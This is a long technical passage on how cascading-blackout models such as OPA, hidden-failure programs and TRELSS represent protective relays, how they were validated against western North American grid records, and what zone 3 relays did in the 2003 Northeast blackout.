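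Neither probability in OPA covers the false trip of a healthy, lightly loaded line next to a fault, which is the event the Cornell group set out to model. The Cornell programs give each exposed neighbour a probability of around 0.01 for such a trip. In OPA, a line below its limit can go out only through a random failure, and the failure of its neighbour does not make this more likely. With the 2019 value of p0 for the smaller network, the chance that a particular neighbour also fails at random that day is about 0.00005, which is 200 times lower than the Cornell figure. In July 1996, a jammed timer at Jim Bridger reacted to a fault on another line and caused a second trip. That trip would be very unlikely in OPA unless the line that tripped were also at its limit.

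### Three lines, one lost

The two kinds of model treat the same event differently. Suppose three identical parallel lines, each with a limit of 120 MW, carry a total of 300 MW to a town with no other supply, 100 MW on each line. One line fails. If nobody intervenes, the other two will each carry 150 MW, 25% over their limit.

OPA redispatches before it checks for overloads. The two lines can deliver at most 240 MW, so the program sheds 60 MW and leaves both lines exactly at their limit, where they count as overloaded. Each then goes out with probability p1 = 0.05, so both stay in service with probability 0.95² ≈ 0.90, and the chance of a further outage is about 10%. If one more line goes out, the program sheds another 120 MW, and the last line has the same 5% chance of going out. The town therefore loses 60 MW with a probability of about 90%, 180 MW with 9%, and the full 300 MW with 0.7%.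 The average loss is about 73 MW.

The hidden-failure program of Chen, Thorp and Dobson checks the flows before it redispatches. It finds a line carrying 150 MW, above its 120 MW limit, and trips it. The last line would then carry 300 MW, so the program trips that one too, and the town loses its whole supply every time.

No relay has a hidden failure in either calculation. The results differ mainly because OPA in effect gives the operators time to respond perfectly after every outage, whereas the hidden-failure program lets the flows settle first. If that program redispatched before checking for overloads, both lines would carry 120 MW and neither would exceed its limit. Only a false trip could then continue the cascade, and at 0.01 per line the probability of one is about 2%. So the chance of a further outage for the same three lines ranges from about 2% to certainty, and in this example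 the assumed speed of the operators matters more than anything about the relays.

### The slow loop

OPA's most distinctive feature is that its grid changes from day to day. At the start of each day, the program multiplies all loads by a factor slightly above 1 (1.00005 in the 2001 version, or about 1.8% growth a year). It also varies the loads at random around their average. If there was a blackout the previous day, the program raises the limits of the lines involved, by 7% in the 2019 study. It adds generating capacity when the spare margin falls below a threshold, but the 2001 version does this only where the connecting lines can carry at least 20% more than the enlarged plant would produce. The program never adds lines, so the grid's layout stays the same for the whole run.

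Demand that grows by 2% a year takes about three and a half years to grow by 7%. A line whose flow keeps pace with demand therefore needs an upgrade about that often, but in OPA a line is upgraded only after a blackout. Dobson and colleagues note that real utilities also respond to near misses and simulated blackouts, so OPA's rule greatly simplifies how engineers decide on upgrades. The rule also depends on what counts as a blackout. *Resilience and performance of the power grid* (2020), which applies a version of OPA with renewable generation to the Balearic Islands, sets the threshold for a blackout at a thousandth of total demand.

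Under these rules, a weak grid has frequent blackouts, which lead to upgrades on many lines. Once the grid is strong, blackouts become rare, upgrades stop, and growing demand uses up the spare capacity. Dobson and colleagues argue that the grid settles into a balance close to the critical loading, where large blackouts become much more likely. They compare it to a sandpile. Falling grains steepen the slope until sand slides and the slope becomes gentler again, so the pile stays near the angle at which avalanches of all sizes occur. Physicists call this self-organized criticality.

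OPA's developers suggest in *Extreme Events Phase 2* (Morgan, Dobson and colleagues, 2011), a report for the California Energy Commission, that this feedback may also be an important reason why the model's results are robust to the details of how it represents each cascade. Suppose a modeller sets p1 too high. The simulated grid has too many blackouts at first, but they lead to upgrades that widen the margins. Lines then reach their limits less often, and the number of blackouts falls part of the way back. A simulation of a fixed grid has no upgrades to offset the error in p1.

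The argument is plausible, but the published experiments support only part of it. In 2001, Carreras and colleagues found that on a fixed network, the lost load rose smoothly as demand passed the critical point if the probability that an overloaded line goes out was set to 0, but jumped if it was set to 1. After they added the upgrades of lines and generators, four artificial networks of 46 to 382 nodes all produced power-law tails with nearly the same slope, between −1.13 and −1.21. This is good evidence that the slope does not depend on the size of the network, but it doesn't test the cascade rule, because the comparison varied only the networks.

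Dobson and colleagues describe a later experiment that comes closer to such a test. On a 118-bus network with the slow loop running, the modellers blocked outages of overloaded lines whenever the number of overloads was below a chosen value, to represent operators who are good at clearing up small problems. Small blackouts became rarer, but once the grid had settled into its new balance, larger ones were more frequent than before. Dobson and colleagues compare this to fighting small forest fires, which lets brush build up until a fire that escapes becomes very large.

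So the slow loop did not cancel the change to the cascade rule. It can probably compensate for a rule that is too harsh or too lenient at every stage of a cascade, since upgrades affect the general level of strain. It is less likely to compensate for an error that affects small and large cascades differently. Hidden failures may well cause such an error, because a relay that misoperates only under severe strain adds outages mostly to cascades that are already large.

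### Variants that put protection back in

Other researchers have added protection to OPA or built it into separate models. *An Interaction Model for Simulation and Mitigation of Cascading Failures* (2014) lists several OPA variants, including an "improved OPA", an "AC OPA" and a version with a different slow process. The AC version replaces the linear approximation with alternating-current equations, which provide the voltages that a distance relay would measure. The improved OPA, which researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing published in 2009, adds relay errors, so a line can trip even when it has spare capacity.

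Chen, Ju and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigation of Cascading Outages*, use an OPA variant in which a line can trip below its limit, an error they call unwanted operation. A line at or above its limit trips with probability 0.999. Below the limit, the probability is 0.001 × M¹⁰, where M is the flow divided by the limit. At 90% of the limit this gives about 0.00035, and at 50% about one in a million. Each line's risk is small, but in a network of 200 lines all loaded to 80%, the chance that at least one trips in a given round is about 2%.

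The formula makes relay errors more likely under heavy load, as the Cornell curves do, but it doesn't account for exposure, so a line at the far end of the grid is as likely to trip as an equally loaded line next to the fault. In the three-line example, the redispatch leaves both surviving lines at their limit, so a further outage is practically certain in this variant, compared with a 10% chance in basic OPA. Most of this tenfold difference comes from the variant's rule for overloaded lines, not from the added relay errors.

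The Manchester model, which Daniel Kirschen's group developed separately from OPA, does include exposure. When one line trips, its neighbours may trip falsely, which engineers call sympathetic tripping. Dobson and colleagues describe the model as combining hidden failures with overloads, grid instability and operators' responses. It runs many random trials to estimate the expected cost of blackouts. Kirschen and colleagues later used it to build a scale of system stress, which relates a grid's loading to the size of its blackouts, and tested the scale on a 1,000-bus system.

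TRELSS (Transmission Reliability Evaluation of Large-Scale Systems), a program from the Electric Power Research Institute and the utility Southern Company, adds information about where the breakers are. A relay can disconnect only what lies between breakers, so a trip meant for one line may also remove other lines, transformers and loads. In TRELSS, a set of equipment that breakers disconnect together is called a protection and control group. In one example from Morgan and colleagues, opening the breakers on a single line isolates three other groups and cuts off the load at four buses.

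The program starts from a list of initiating events and has no random element, so the same event always leads to the same cascade. After each outage it solves the flows and applies its rules in a fixed order. It first disconnects loads at buses where the voltage is too low. If no load qualifies, it trips generators with low terminal voltage. If no generator qualifies, it trips the whole group containing the most overloaded line. Morgan and colleagues set the overload threshold at 120% of the line's rating. The cascade ends when no rule applies, when the equations have no solution, or after 20 rounds.

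Morgan and colleagues ran TRELSS on a 16,157-bus model of the entire western grid, with about 38,000 initiating events. The groups made a visible difference in one of the worst cases, which began with the loss of six lines and transformers at a 230 kV substation. Two more lines overloaded and tripped, and then a single 115 kV line tripped. Because of the model's breaker arrangement, that trip also disconnected four other 115 kV lines. The cascade then removed seventeen 60 kV lines and ended with 3,595 MW of load lost. OPA would have removed only the first 115 kV line, leaving the other four in service unless they too were at their limits.

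TRELSS simulates what a correct trip disconnects but doesn't generate incorrect trips. Morgan and colleagues compared it with a real disturbance in the Northwest that began when a construction crane hit a transmission tower. The fault caused a transformer relay with incorrect settings to misoperate, which took out two 240 kV lines. Another line then overloaded and hit a tree, and the area lost about 338 MW. The team entered the loss of the transformer, both 240 kV lines and the overloaded line as the initiating event, and TRELSS calculated a loss of 223 MW from that point on. Because the hidden failure was part of the input, the comparison tests how well the program follows a cascade after a misoperation, not whether it would have predicted the misoperation. Morgan and colleagues also note that the program could not capture relay actions or frequency events, and that the simulated grid was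 in its heavy-summer state while the disturbance happened in spring.

The team also did not know where the breakers were. They had TRELSS place them automatically across the whole western grid, according to standard protection practice, so some of the resulting groups are probably wrong. The system model that western operators use to estimate the state of the grid had the correct positions, and Morgan and colleagues name access to that data as one of the most significant near-term improvements they could make.

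## Does matching blackout statistics show that relays are modelled correctly?

Matching blackout statistics does not by itself show that relays are modelled correctly. The OPA team has twice compared its model with records from the western North American grid, and the simulated blackouts eventually resembled the recorded ones in size and in the number of lines lost. But the team adjusted p1, the probability that an overloaded line goes out, to get this result, and quite different values of p1 have fitted the same grid. The fit is reasonable evidence that OPA gets the overall spread of outages about right, but poor evidence about relays, because they are only one of the many things that p1 represents.

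### What the records contain

The blackout sizes come from NERC, which published utilities' disturbance reports for 1984 to 2006. A utility has to report an event that interrupts at least 300 MW of its load for more than 15 minutes, forces it to shed at least 100 MW under emergency rules, or cuts off more than 50,000 customers for an hour. Reports of smaller events are mostly voluntary. In *Trends in the History of Large Blackouts in the United States*, Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2008) merged 933 reports into 861 events, because one blackout can appear in several reports. Only 277 of those events lost 300 MW or more. Reports of small events became much more common after 1995, perhaps only because utilities had become more willing to file them.

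The western part of this record is smaller still. In *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016) counted 185 western blackouts with a recorded loss of load in 22 years. For four of the largest, they replaced NERC's figure with a higher one from later accounts, because utilities file the original reports in a hurry. They fitted a power law to the 102 blackouts above 260 MW and found α = 0.98 ± 0.10, where the chance of a blackout larger than x falls as x^−α. Blackouts above 10,000 MW come about once every 11 years on average, so the 22-year record holds only about two.

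The slope α has an uncertainty of ±0.10, which doubles to ±0.20 for a 95% range, a band about 0.4 wide. In the Cornell group's hidden-failure program, run on a model of this same grid, the slope changed by about that much when the false-trip probability changed fourfold. So even if that program were right in every other respect, the records could barely distinguish between two sets of relays whose false-trip probabilities differ fourfold.

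The second source is a record of 8,864 individual line outages over ten years at a single western utility, the Bonneville Power Administration. The OPA team assumes that these outages are representative of the whole western grid. The team groups outages that follow closely on one another into cascades and divides each cascade into generations. The propagation, λ, is the number of outages in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. If ten outages lead to three more, λ is 0.3. An IEEE working group's review, *Benchmarking and Validation of Cascading Failure Analysis Tools* (Bialek, Ciapessoni, Cirio and colleagues, 2016), reports that in Bonneville's records λ increases as a cascade continues and then seems to level off.

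None of these quantities identifies a relay. Hines and colleagues sorted the NERC events by cause, and equipment failure was the most common, at about 30%. But they classified each blackout by what started it, so a relay that misoperated ten minutes later would not appear.

### The 2013 validation

Carreras, Newman, Dobson and Degala published the first comparison in 2013, in *Validating OPA with WECC Data*. (WECC, the Western Electricity Coordinating Council, oversees the reliability of the western grid.) They used a 1,553-bus network and values of p1 from 0.05 to 0.10. Blackout frequency, load lost and the number of line outages all fitted the records well, but propagation fitted poorly. This matters here because, of the four measures, propagation most closely reflects how one outage causes the next, a process that involves relays.

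A table in the 2013 paper labels the blackout frequency as annual, but the comparison between OPA and the real grid makes sense only if the frequency is daily. OPA produced 0.03 to 0.04 blackouts above 300 MW per unit of time. As an annual rate, that would mean one such blackout every 25 to 33 years, but the western grid has several a year. Carreras, Newman and Dobson later used the intervals between western blackouts to estimate a rate of 0.015 to 0.034 a day, which supports the daily reading.

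Even then, the blackout rates match less closely than they appear to. The rate estimated from the intervals seems to cover reported western blackouts of every size, since 185 in 22 years is 0.023 a day. The records contain 102 blackouts above 260 MW in 22 years, or fewer than five a year. If OPA's figure is a daily rate, the model produces 11 to 15 blackouts a year above 300 MW, which is two to three times as many large blackouts as the records contain. The shape of the size distribution can still be right.

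### The 2019 validation

Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2019 on three models of the western grid, with 1,553, 2,504 and 19,402 buses. They searched for parameters on the smallest network, where they could simulate 200,000 days, or nearly 550 years. They then adapted the parameters to the larger networks by reducing p0 and p1 in inverse proportion to the number of lines. The number of lines times p1 is 63 in all three networks, so if every line in one of them were overloaded at once, about 63 would go out.

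They had also changed the model since 2013. Daily demand now followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7%, taken from 304 days of New England data, instead of varying evenly within a fixed band. They also redefined a blackout as any cascade that lost more than 0.0001 of total demand, or 0.0004 if no line outages followed the first event. With a western demand of around 150,000 MW, these thresholds are about 15 MW and 60 MW, well below the size at which utilities must file a report.

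OPA matched the records on the 2,504-bus network without any retuning, but the team reported that it failed "fairly badly" on the 19,402-bus network. It failed because of the network's shape. In the meshed core of a grid, power can reach a town by several paths, but at the edges many lines form trees, where each town depends on a single path. Only 11% of the lines in the smallest model are tree-like, compared with 56% in the largest.

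The team tested this explanation by simplifying the large network in three steps. They first replaced each tree with a single bus that had the same total load and generation, which left 8,590 buses, and then pruned further to 7,427 and 4,866. OPA matched the records on all three reduced networks with the original scaling rule. On the full network, changing p0 for the tree-like lines made no significant difference, but dividing p1 by ten on those lines removed the mismatch.

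| Network | Tree-like lines | p1 | Match with the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,553 buses (2013) | 11% | 0.05 to 0.10 | Good, except for propagation |
| 1,553 buses (2019) | 11% | 0.030 | Good |
| 2,504 buses (2019) | 19% | 0.019 | Good, without retuning |
| 19,402 buses (2019) | 56% | 0.0028 | Poor |
| 19,402 buses, adjusted (2019) | 56% | 0.0028, and 0.00028 on tree-like lines | Good |

The success on the 2,504-bus network is better evidence than the final success on the 19,402-bus network, because the team had fixed the parameters beforehand. On the larger network, they added a factor after seeing the model fail and chose its size to make the curves agree. A full run on that network took 50 days of computing, so they probably had little chance to try many alternatives.

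Their reason for the factor of ten is OPA's upgrade rule. When a tree-like line goes out, everything beyond it loses power, so there is always a blackout and OPA always upgrades the line. In a meshed area an outage rarely causes a blackout, so upgrades are less frequent. Upgrades stay balanced across the grid only if overloaded lines in the trees go out less often. This is a sensible argument about the model, but it isn't based on how engineers protect tree-like lines or how often the relays on them misoperate.

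### Why p1 cannot be a property of relays

The scaling rule makes sense as a way to keep a transmission corridor's outage risk the same when a model divides it into more lines. Suppose the 1,553-bus model draws a corridor as one line, and the 19,402-bus model draws it as ten lines in series. When the corridor is overloaded, all ten lines are too. If each had a 0.03 probability of going out, the corridor would fail about 26% of the time, compared with 3% in the coarser model. With a probability of 0.003 for each line, the risk is again about 3%.

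But a relay's reliability does not depend on how finely the network is modelled, and the adjustment for trees widens the gap between the two models. An overloaded line has about a 1 in 34 chance of going out in the coarse model, and 1 in 3,500 if it belongs to a tree in the detailed one. The claim that p1 cannot be a property of relays is an inference from these values, not the OPA team's conclusion. Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues say that p1 is not arbitrary. They call it "a poorly determined physical parameter" and count the layout of the network among the factors that determine it.

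For the 1,553-bus network, p1 was two to three times higher in 2013 than in 2019, although the grid is the same and the data are similar. The new treatment of demand and the new blackout thresholds may well account for the gap. If so, p1 changed because of a decision about how customers' demand varies, which has nothing to do with protection. In the 2019 paper, several sets of parameters also match the records reasonably well, although they are fairly close together when the team keeps each parameter within a plausible range.

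### How different causes produce the same distribution

Blackout sizes are weak evidence about relays for a more general reason, which the branching process illustrates. *Initial review of methods for cascading failure analysis* (Baldick, Chowdhury, Dobson and colleagues, 2008), an IEEE task force paper, describes this model as one of a family that leaves out the grid and represents only how failures multiply.

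Suppose that each outage causes on average a further outages through overloads and b further outages through relay errors, and that both numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of independent events. The total number of further outages is then also Poisson, with mean λ = a + b. If a cascade starts from one outage and λ is below 1, the probability that it ends with n outages in all is

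P(n) = (λn)ⁿ⁻¹ · e^(−λn) / n!

This formula depends only on the sum a + b. Suppose one grid has a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, and another has a = 0.1 and b = 0.4. In both, λ is 0.5, so about 61% of first outages lead to no more, 18% lead to exactly one more, and 21% lead to at least two more. No amount of data on cascade sizes could distinguish the two grids. The average cascade in both has 1/(1 − λ) = 2 outages, but perfect relays would cut this to 1.67 in the first grid, where overloads dominate, and to 1.11 in the second, where relay errors dominate. An engineer deciding whether to replace relays therefore needs to know a and b separately.

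Real cascades also provide data on each line's location, its loading, and how many seconds passed before it tripped. With enough of this information, an analyst could separate overloads from relay errors. The OPA validations do not use it, because they compare sizes, counts and propagation.

*Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series* (2004), by Carreras, Newman and colleagues from the OPA team, analysed 15 years of North American blackouts and found a power-law tail and moderate correlations over long periods. The same analysis of a simulated sandpile gave results of the same form. The team took this as support for the idea that the grid, like the sandpile, settles near its critical point. But a sandpile has no lines, voltages or relays, so the comparison also suggests that many different mechanisms could produce the same curve.

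Weron and Simonsen (2005), in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, doubted even the sandpile analogy. They questioned self-organized criticality as an explanation because, in a 19-year series, the intervals between blackouts had a fatter tail than an exponential distribution and the number of blackouts varied with the season. Carreras, Newman and Dobson replied that a random process whose average rate drifts slowly over the years fits the intervals well. They added that the intervals depend on what sets off blackouts, such as storms, and so can't show whether the grid is near a critical point. If they are right, matching the intervals isn't evidence for self-organized criticality either.

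Their 2016 data also raise another problem for OPA. If each blackout leads to upgrades that affect later ones, as in OPA's slow loop, the series of blackouts should show some memory. One measure of memory is the Hurst exponent, which is 0.5 for a series with none and higher when large values tend to follow large values over long periods. It was 0.60 for load lost and 0.62 for customers affected in the eastern grid, but 0.46 and 0.53 in the western grid, where the team validated OPA. The team calls the western correlations weaker and less conclusive. A 22-year record is short, so this result doesn't refute the slow loop. But it leaves the fit to blackout sizes and outage counts as the main support for the loop in the West, and other mechanisms could also produce that fit.

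### What OPA is meant to do

OPA's developers can fairly answer part of this criticism by saying that they never offered the model as a description of protection. Checking every sequence of k failures among n components takes about nᵏ simulations, so every modeller has to leave things out. One option that Baldick and colleagues list is a simplified grid that explains the "bulk properties" of cascades without modelling all the equipment. Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues state that OPA calculates the long-term risk of an evolving grid, not the short-term risk of a fixed one. Bialek and colleagues support judging a model by its purpose, since they recommend comparing it with reality on the quantities that people will use it to draw conclusions about.

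The validations are useful to a planner who wants to know how often 5,000 MW blackouts happen compared with 500 MW ones under the present way of running the grid. The size distribution is the right thing to check for that question, and the planner doesn't need to know how much of p1 comes from relays and how much from trees or operators.

Matching past blackout statistics is weaker evidence when the model is used to predict the effects of a change. The OPA team also wants to evaluate the long-term effects of upgrading the transmission system, but a match with past records supports p1 only for the mixture of causes that operated in the past. *Risk Assessment of Cascading Outages* (Vaiman, Bell and colleagues, 2011) lists 13 immediate causes of the later trips in a cascade, among them hidden failures and unsuitable settings, voltage collapse, stalled motors, software errors and mistakes by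 operators. According to the paper, a large cascade typically involves several or even most of these. A programme to replace relays across the West would lower p1, and a change that made relay errors more common would raise it, but the validations do not show by how much because they do not divide p1 among its causes.

Bialek and colleagues write that a good match with blackout statistics "does not necessarily prove that the simulation is valid", though it is a positive sign that the simulation captures important features of cascading. They think a mismatch permits firmer conclusions. For example, nobody should trust a simulator for long cascades if it cannot reproduce a heavy tail. The history of OPA supports this view. The team learned more from the failure on 19,402 buses than from the successes on smaller networks, because the failure revealed a difference between meshed and tree-like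 parts of the grid that they had overlooked.

### How far simulators agree on which lines fail

Modellers could instead check whether a simulator produces the right sequence of trips, which would test its treatment of relays much more directly. Bialek and colleagues consider an exact match too strict a requirement, because a cascade involves many thresholds. A line just under its limit in one simulation may be just over it in another and trip, after which the two cascades diverge. Even the real grid could respond differently to the same event on successive days. So two simulators can both be properly validated and still give different sequences after the same first outage.

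Tuning a model until it reproduces a known blackout is also limited evidence that its relays are modelled correctly. For the western blackout of 10 August 1996, which cut off 30,390 MW, engineers had to substantially adjust their models of grid components before the simulation matched the recorded data. Bialek and colleagues doubt that tuning to one event consistently improves predictions of others. They also describe a test on a model of the Italian grid that compared a fast simulator with a detailed dynamic one. The outages in the two simulators matched well in the early stages, when slow overloads dominated, and poorly in the later stages. Hidden failures that only severe strain exposes would act mainly in those later stages.

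Ciapessoni, Cirio and colleagues (2018) ran several widely used simulators on one standard test grid, the RTS-96, in *Benchmarking Quasi-Steady State Cascading Outage Analysis Methodologies*. All were quasi-steady-state tools, meaning that they calculate the settled flows after each outage and skip the swings in between. The researchers compared the expected loss of load, the distributions of lost load and lost lines, and the lines that each tool ranked as most critical. They found common trends but also discrepancies, and concluded that the choice of tool can affect a study's recommendations.

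Cotilla-Sanchez (2024), in *Modeling Cascading Failures in Power Systems*, measured the line-by-line disagreement between dcsimsep, a quasi-steady-state simulator that uses the DC load flow, and COSMIC, a dynamic simulator that follows generators and relays through time. The two share a code base, and he matched their overload relays as closely as he could, so their differences should come mostly from the physics and COSMIC's additional relays. He ran both on the RTS-96, which has 120 lines, for all 7,140 possible pairs of initial outages and an equal number of random triples.

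He measured agreement in each cascade by dividing the number of lines that tripped in both simulators after the initial outages by the number that tripped in either. The result is 1 if the same lines tripped in both simulators and 0 if they had no tripped lines in common. The average over 103 cascades was 0.27. It was 0.56 for the 26 cascades that began with two outages and 0.17 for the 77 that began with three. For example, if each simulator trips seven further lines and two of them are the same, the agreement is 2/12, or about 0.17.

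The distributions looked much more alike than the individual cascades. The number of lines lost followed a very similar pattern in the two simulators for medium-sized cascades. The load lost was similar for small blackouts but diverged for medium and large ones, where COSMIC had the heavier tail. The most important lines were also mostly the same in both simulators. Every line in dcsimsep's five highest ranks for initial outages was also on COSMIC's list, and four of the five lines most often involved in later trips were the same.

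As in the branching example, two programs can give nearly the same distribution of lines lost while disagreeing about most of the lines in a given cascade. Their agreement on critical lines is encouraging for deciding where to reinforce the grid, but it rests on one small test system and 103 cascades. The comparison also leaves out the relays that interested the Cornell group. Cotilla-Sanchez gave COSMIC a simple zone 1 distance relay, which covers its own line, but no long-reaching zone 3 relay of the kind that tripped in 2003.

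*Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems* (2014), the paper that introduced COSMIC, notes that no single model captures all the mechanisms of cascading. Adding more mechanisms to a model can change the results considerably. *A Decoupled Approach for Modeling N-k Interdiction with Induced Failures* (2026) looks for the initial line failures that would do the most damage, and calculates separately which further lines the grid's automatic response would disconnect. When a dynamic simulation replaced a simpler rule for that response on a 240-bus test system, more lines failed and more customers lost power. This comparison shows that the assumed response of automatic devices affects the estimated damage, but it cannot show which model is closer to a real grid.

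Simple rules are still common. *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems* (2026) simulates every possible double line failure in its European scenarios, except those that trivially split the network, and removes all overloaded lines at each step "to represent protection actions". In OPA's terms this is p1 = 1, whereas the OPA team used about 0.003 for its detailed western network. The two values aren't quite comparable, because OPA first redispatches the generators and so caps every flow at the line's limit. Still, the gap between them gives some idea of how little agreement there is on how to model protection.

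Machine-learning predictors can inherit these assumptions. *Foundation Models Meet Power Grid Topology for Cascade Prediction* (2026) uses cascades simulated on standard networks of 118 and 300 buses. Each cascade starts with two failures, then loses one line at a time to overload, with flows calculated by DC load flow. The predictor's accuracy therefore measures how well it reproduces this simulator. The data never include a defective relay tripping a lightly loaded line next to a fault, so a predictor could score perfectly and still be unable to anticipate such a trip.

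## What did relays do in the 2003 Northeast blackout, and do the models contain it?

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to some 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. The line relays worked as their owners had set them, but some did much to spread the blackout by disconnecting lines that had no fault. OPA and the hidden-failure programs model part of what happened, mainly how overloads pass from line to line, but they omit most of what made the relays act as they did, including low voltage and causes shared by several lines.

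### Three lines and some trees

The cascade began on the network of FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. Its alarm software had stopped working at 14:14, and its operators suspected nothing for about an hour and a half. During that time, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the company lost three 345 kV lines in 36 minutes because each touched a tree. Harding–Chamberlin tripped at 15:05 while carrying 44% of its rating, and Hanna–Juniper at 15:32 at 88%. Star–South Canton had touched a tree at 14:27, but its breakers reclosed automatically. It tripped for good at 15:41, at 93% of its emergency rating, the load a line may carry for a limited time.

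In all three cases the relays correctly cleared a real fault. The relay data from Harding–Chamberlin matched the usual pattern for a tree contact, and investigators used it to locate a tree with burn marks almost 36 feet up. A tree-trimming crew working three spans away saw the contact on Hanna–Juniper.

Past outages gave little warning of tree contacts. From 2001 until that afternoon, FirstEnergy knew of no sustained outage on these lines caused by a tree. Hanna–Juniper had gone out six times in 2001, and a company vice president told investigators that a relay failure had caused one of those outages and misoperations of the relay scheme had caused two. An analyst with only these records would have worried more about the relays on that line than about the trees. But FirstEnergy's inspection flights in 2001 and 2002 had noted many trees that needed clearing.

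With three 345 kV lines gone, power for Cleveland and Akron moved onto the 138 kV network beneath them. Lines there began to overheat, sag and short-circuit, and sixteen eventually failed. Two breakers also malfunctioned. At West Akron, power had begun to flow backwards through a transformer, from the 69 kV system into the 138 kV system, and a relay that monitors the direction of flow signaled a breaker to open although there was no fault. NERC (2004) reports that investigators believe the breaker was slow to respond. That delay set off the backup timer for a failed breaker, which disconnected the whole 138 kV bus and opened the five remaining lines at once.

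The West Akron breaker is the closest thing in the Ohio sequence to a hidden failure in the original sense. A slow breaker does no harm until it has to open, and this one had to open because earlier outages had reversed the flow of power. Most of the cascade programs would have trouble representing this, because they remove one line at a time. TRELSS trips whole groups of equipment between breakers, so it could represent the loss of all five lines, but only if the user entered the failure by hand.

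### From Sammis–Star to Lake Erie

By 15:42 the Sammis–Star line, the last 345 kV path into northern Ohio from the southeast, was above its emergency rating, but it stayed in service for another 24 minutes. At 16:05:55 the 138 kV Dale–West Canton line, which had been running at 160 to 180% of its normal rating, sagged into a tree and tripped. Its power shifted to Sammis–Star, which a zone 3 relay tripped at 16:05:57.

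There was no fault on or near Sammis–Star. The line was carrying 2,850 A against an emergency rating of 2,193 A, and voltage in the area was low, about 91% of normal at the Star end. The ratio of voltage to current had therefore fallen into the relay's outermost zone, and the relay could not distinguish this from a distant short circuit. According to NERC, the zone reached so far because the relay, at the Sammis end, had to detect a fault on the far side of a transformer at the Star substation in case a breaker there failed to open. A transformer adds a lot of impedance, so covering it takes a long reach.

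The trip cut the 345 kV path from southeastern to northern Ohio completely. The grid settled again, and for three minutes the power found other ways around. Then the trips resumed:

- At 16:08:59 the Galion–Ohio Central–Muskingum line went out after a mixture of ground faults and a zone 3 trip.
- At 16:09:06 a zone 3 relay tripped East Lima–Fostoria Central, where the voltage was down to 80%. The flow from Michigan into northern Ohio jumped from 200 MW to 2,300 MW.
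- About ninety seconds later, at 16:10:36, three lines in south-central Michigan (Argenta–Battle Creek, Argenta–Tompkins and Battle Creek–Oneida) tripped within 0.6 seconds. Two more followed by 16:10:38.4 and cut eastern Michigan off from the west of the state.
- At 16:10:38.6 a zone 3 relay opened the last 345 kV line from Cleveland east into Pennsylvania.

The Task Force counts thirteen important lines that tripped on zone 3 between 16:06:01 and 16:10:38.6, after Sammis–Star. The count includes trips by several zone 2 relays in Michigan whose owner had set them to work like zone 3, reaching more than 200% beyond the line with no deliberate delay. All of these relays "operated according to their settings", and the Task Force calls them the common mode of failure that sped up the cascade's geographic spread. In a common-mode failure, several devices fail together from a shared cause, here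 their long reach.

After 16:10:38, Detroit, Cleveland and Toledo could draw outside power only through Ontario. A surge that peaked at 3,700 MW flowed towards them through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario, then reversed within about a second. Generators fell out of step with one another. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units had shut down and most of the affected area had lost power.

Relays also limited the damage. Two lines from Homer City in Pennsylvania into New York are 177 and 207 miles long, and a long line has a high impedance, so even its zone 1 covers a large region of the chart. When the surge arrived, the relays on these lines tripped immediately, though neither line had a fault. These trips and others further east separated the collapsing region from the rest of the eastern grid, most of which stayed in service. An engineer judging each relay by whether its own line had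 a fault would mark these trips as mistakes, just like the ones in Ohio and Michigan. Bae and Thorp's proof that a more reliable relay cannot make a blackout more likely doesn't cover this case, because it concerns whether a blackout happens, not how far it spreads.

### Did the relays cause the blackout?

The Task Force concluded that the relays did not cause the blackout but "greatly expanded and accelerated" its spread. It reasoned that if the lines had not tripped on zones 2 and 3, each might have stayed in service, growing hotter, for as long as 20 to 30 minutes before it sagged into something. The Dale–West Canton line had lasted 20 minutes under a very heavy overload. The grid would probably have readjusted after each loss, because it did not become dynamically unstable until at least 16:10:38. With 15 minutes to an hour to act, someone might have recognised the problem and disconnected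 enough customers to stop the spread.

This argument is stronger about the lines than about the operators. Overloaded lines in Ohio held for 20 minutes or more that afternoon. But FirstEnergy's operators had 24 minutes between the loss of Star–South Canton and the loss of Sammis–Star, and they shed no load, although neighbouring utilities were telling them about tripped lines. The investigators calculated that cutting 1,500 MW in the Cleveland and Akron area before 16:05:57 could have averted the blackout, but FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme to do so. Extra time would therefore have helped only if people had used it differently from those 24 minutes, and the Task Force claims only that this was possible.

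The estimate of 20 to 30 minutes also fits the Sammis–Star line poorly. NERC points out that substation equipment, not conductor temperature, set the line's rating, so sag was not an issue. It is unclear what would have failed first, or when.

NERC uses the word "cause" more strictly, for conditions that were in place before Sammis–Star tripped and were each necessary and together sufficient for the blackout. These include FirstEnergy's lack of awareness, its failure to trim trees, and failures by the regional coordinators who should have helped. NERC lists the effects of zone 3 relays separately, among deficiencies that needed further investigation. It also refuses to name objects as causes, because it says blaming a tree "serves no useful purpose" when people were responsible for cutting it.

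Engineers chose the relay settings, so people were responsible for them just as they were for the neglected trees. The Sammis–Star trip, which NERC treats as the turning point, came from a zone 3 relay. If that relay had ignored heavy load, the turning point would have come later or perhaps not at all. It seems that the neglected trees and the control room's poor view of the grid put the system in danger, and the relay settings determined how quickly that danger became a regional collapse. NERC later wrote a rule on how much load a relay must allow without tripping.

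### How a relay can trip a line below its rating

Sammis–Star was well above its rating when it tripped. The same kind of relay can also trip a line within its rating. A worked example with invented but realistic numbers shows how.

A distance relay responds to the voltage, the current, and the phase angle θ between them. As GE Vernova's *Methods for Analyzing, Generalizing, and Visualizing Relay Response* explains, engineers reduce these to two quantities so that they can plot them. They use θ to split the apparent impedance Z into a resistance, R = Z cos θ, and a reactance, X = Z sin θ, so each state of the line is a point on a chart of R against X. When a line carries mostly real power, the kind that does useful work, θ is small and the point lies near the R axis. As the share of reactive power grows, θ grows and the point moves towards the X axis.

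The relay's trip region is typically a circle through the origin. Its diameter, the reach, points along an angle close to that of the line's own impedance, because a fault on the line appears there. Let the reach be 200 ohms at 85°. An angle drawn inside a semicircle is a right angle, so the distance from the origin to the circle in any other direction θ is

Z_trip = 200 × cos(85° − θ)

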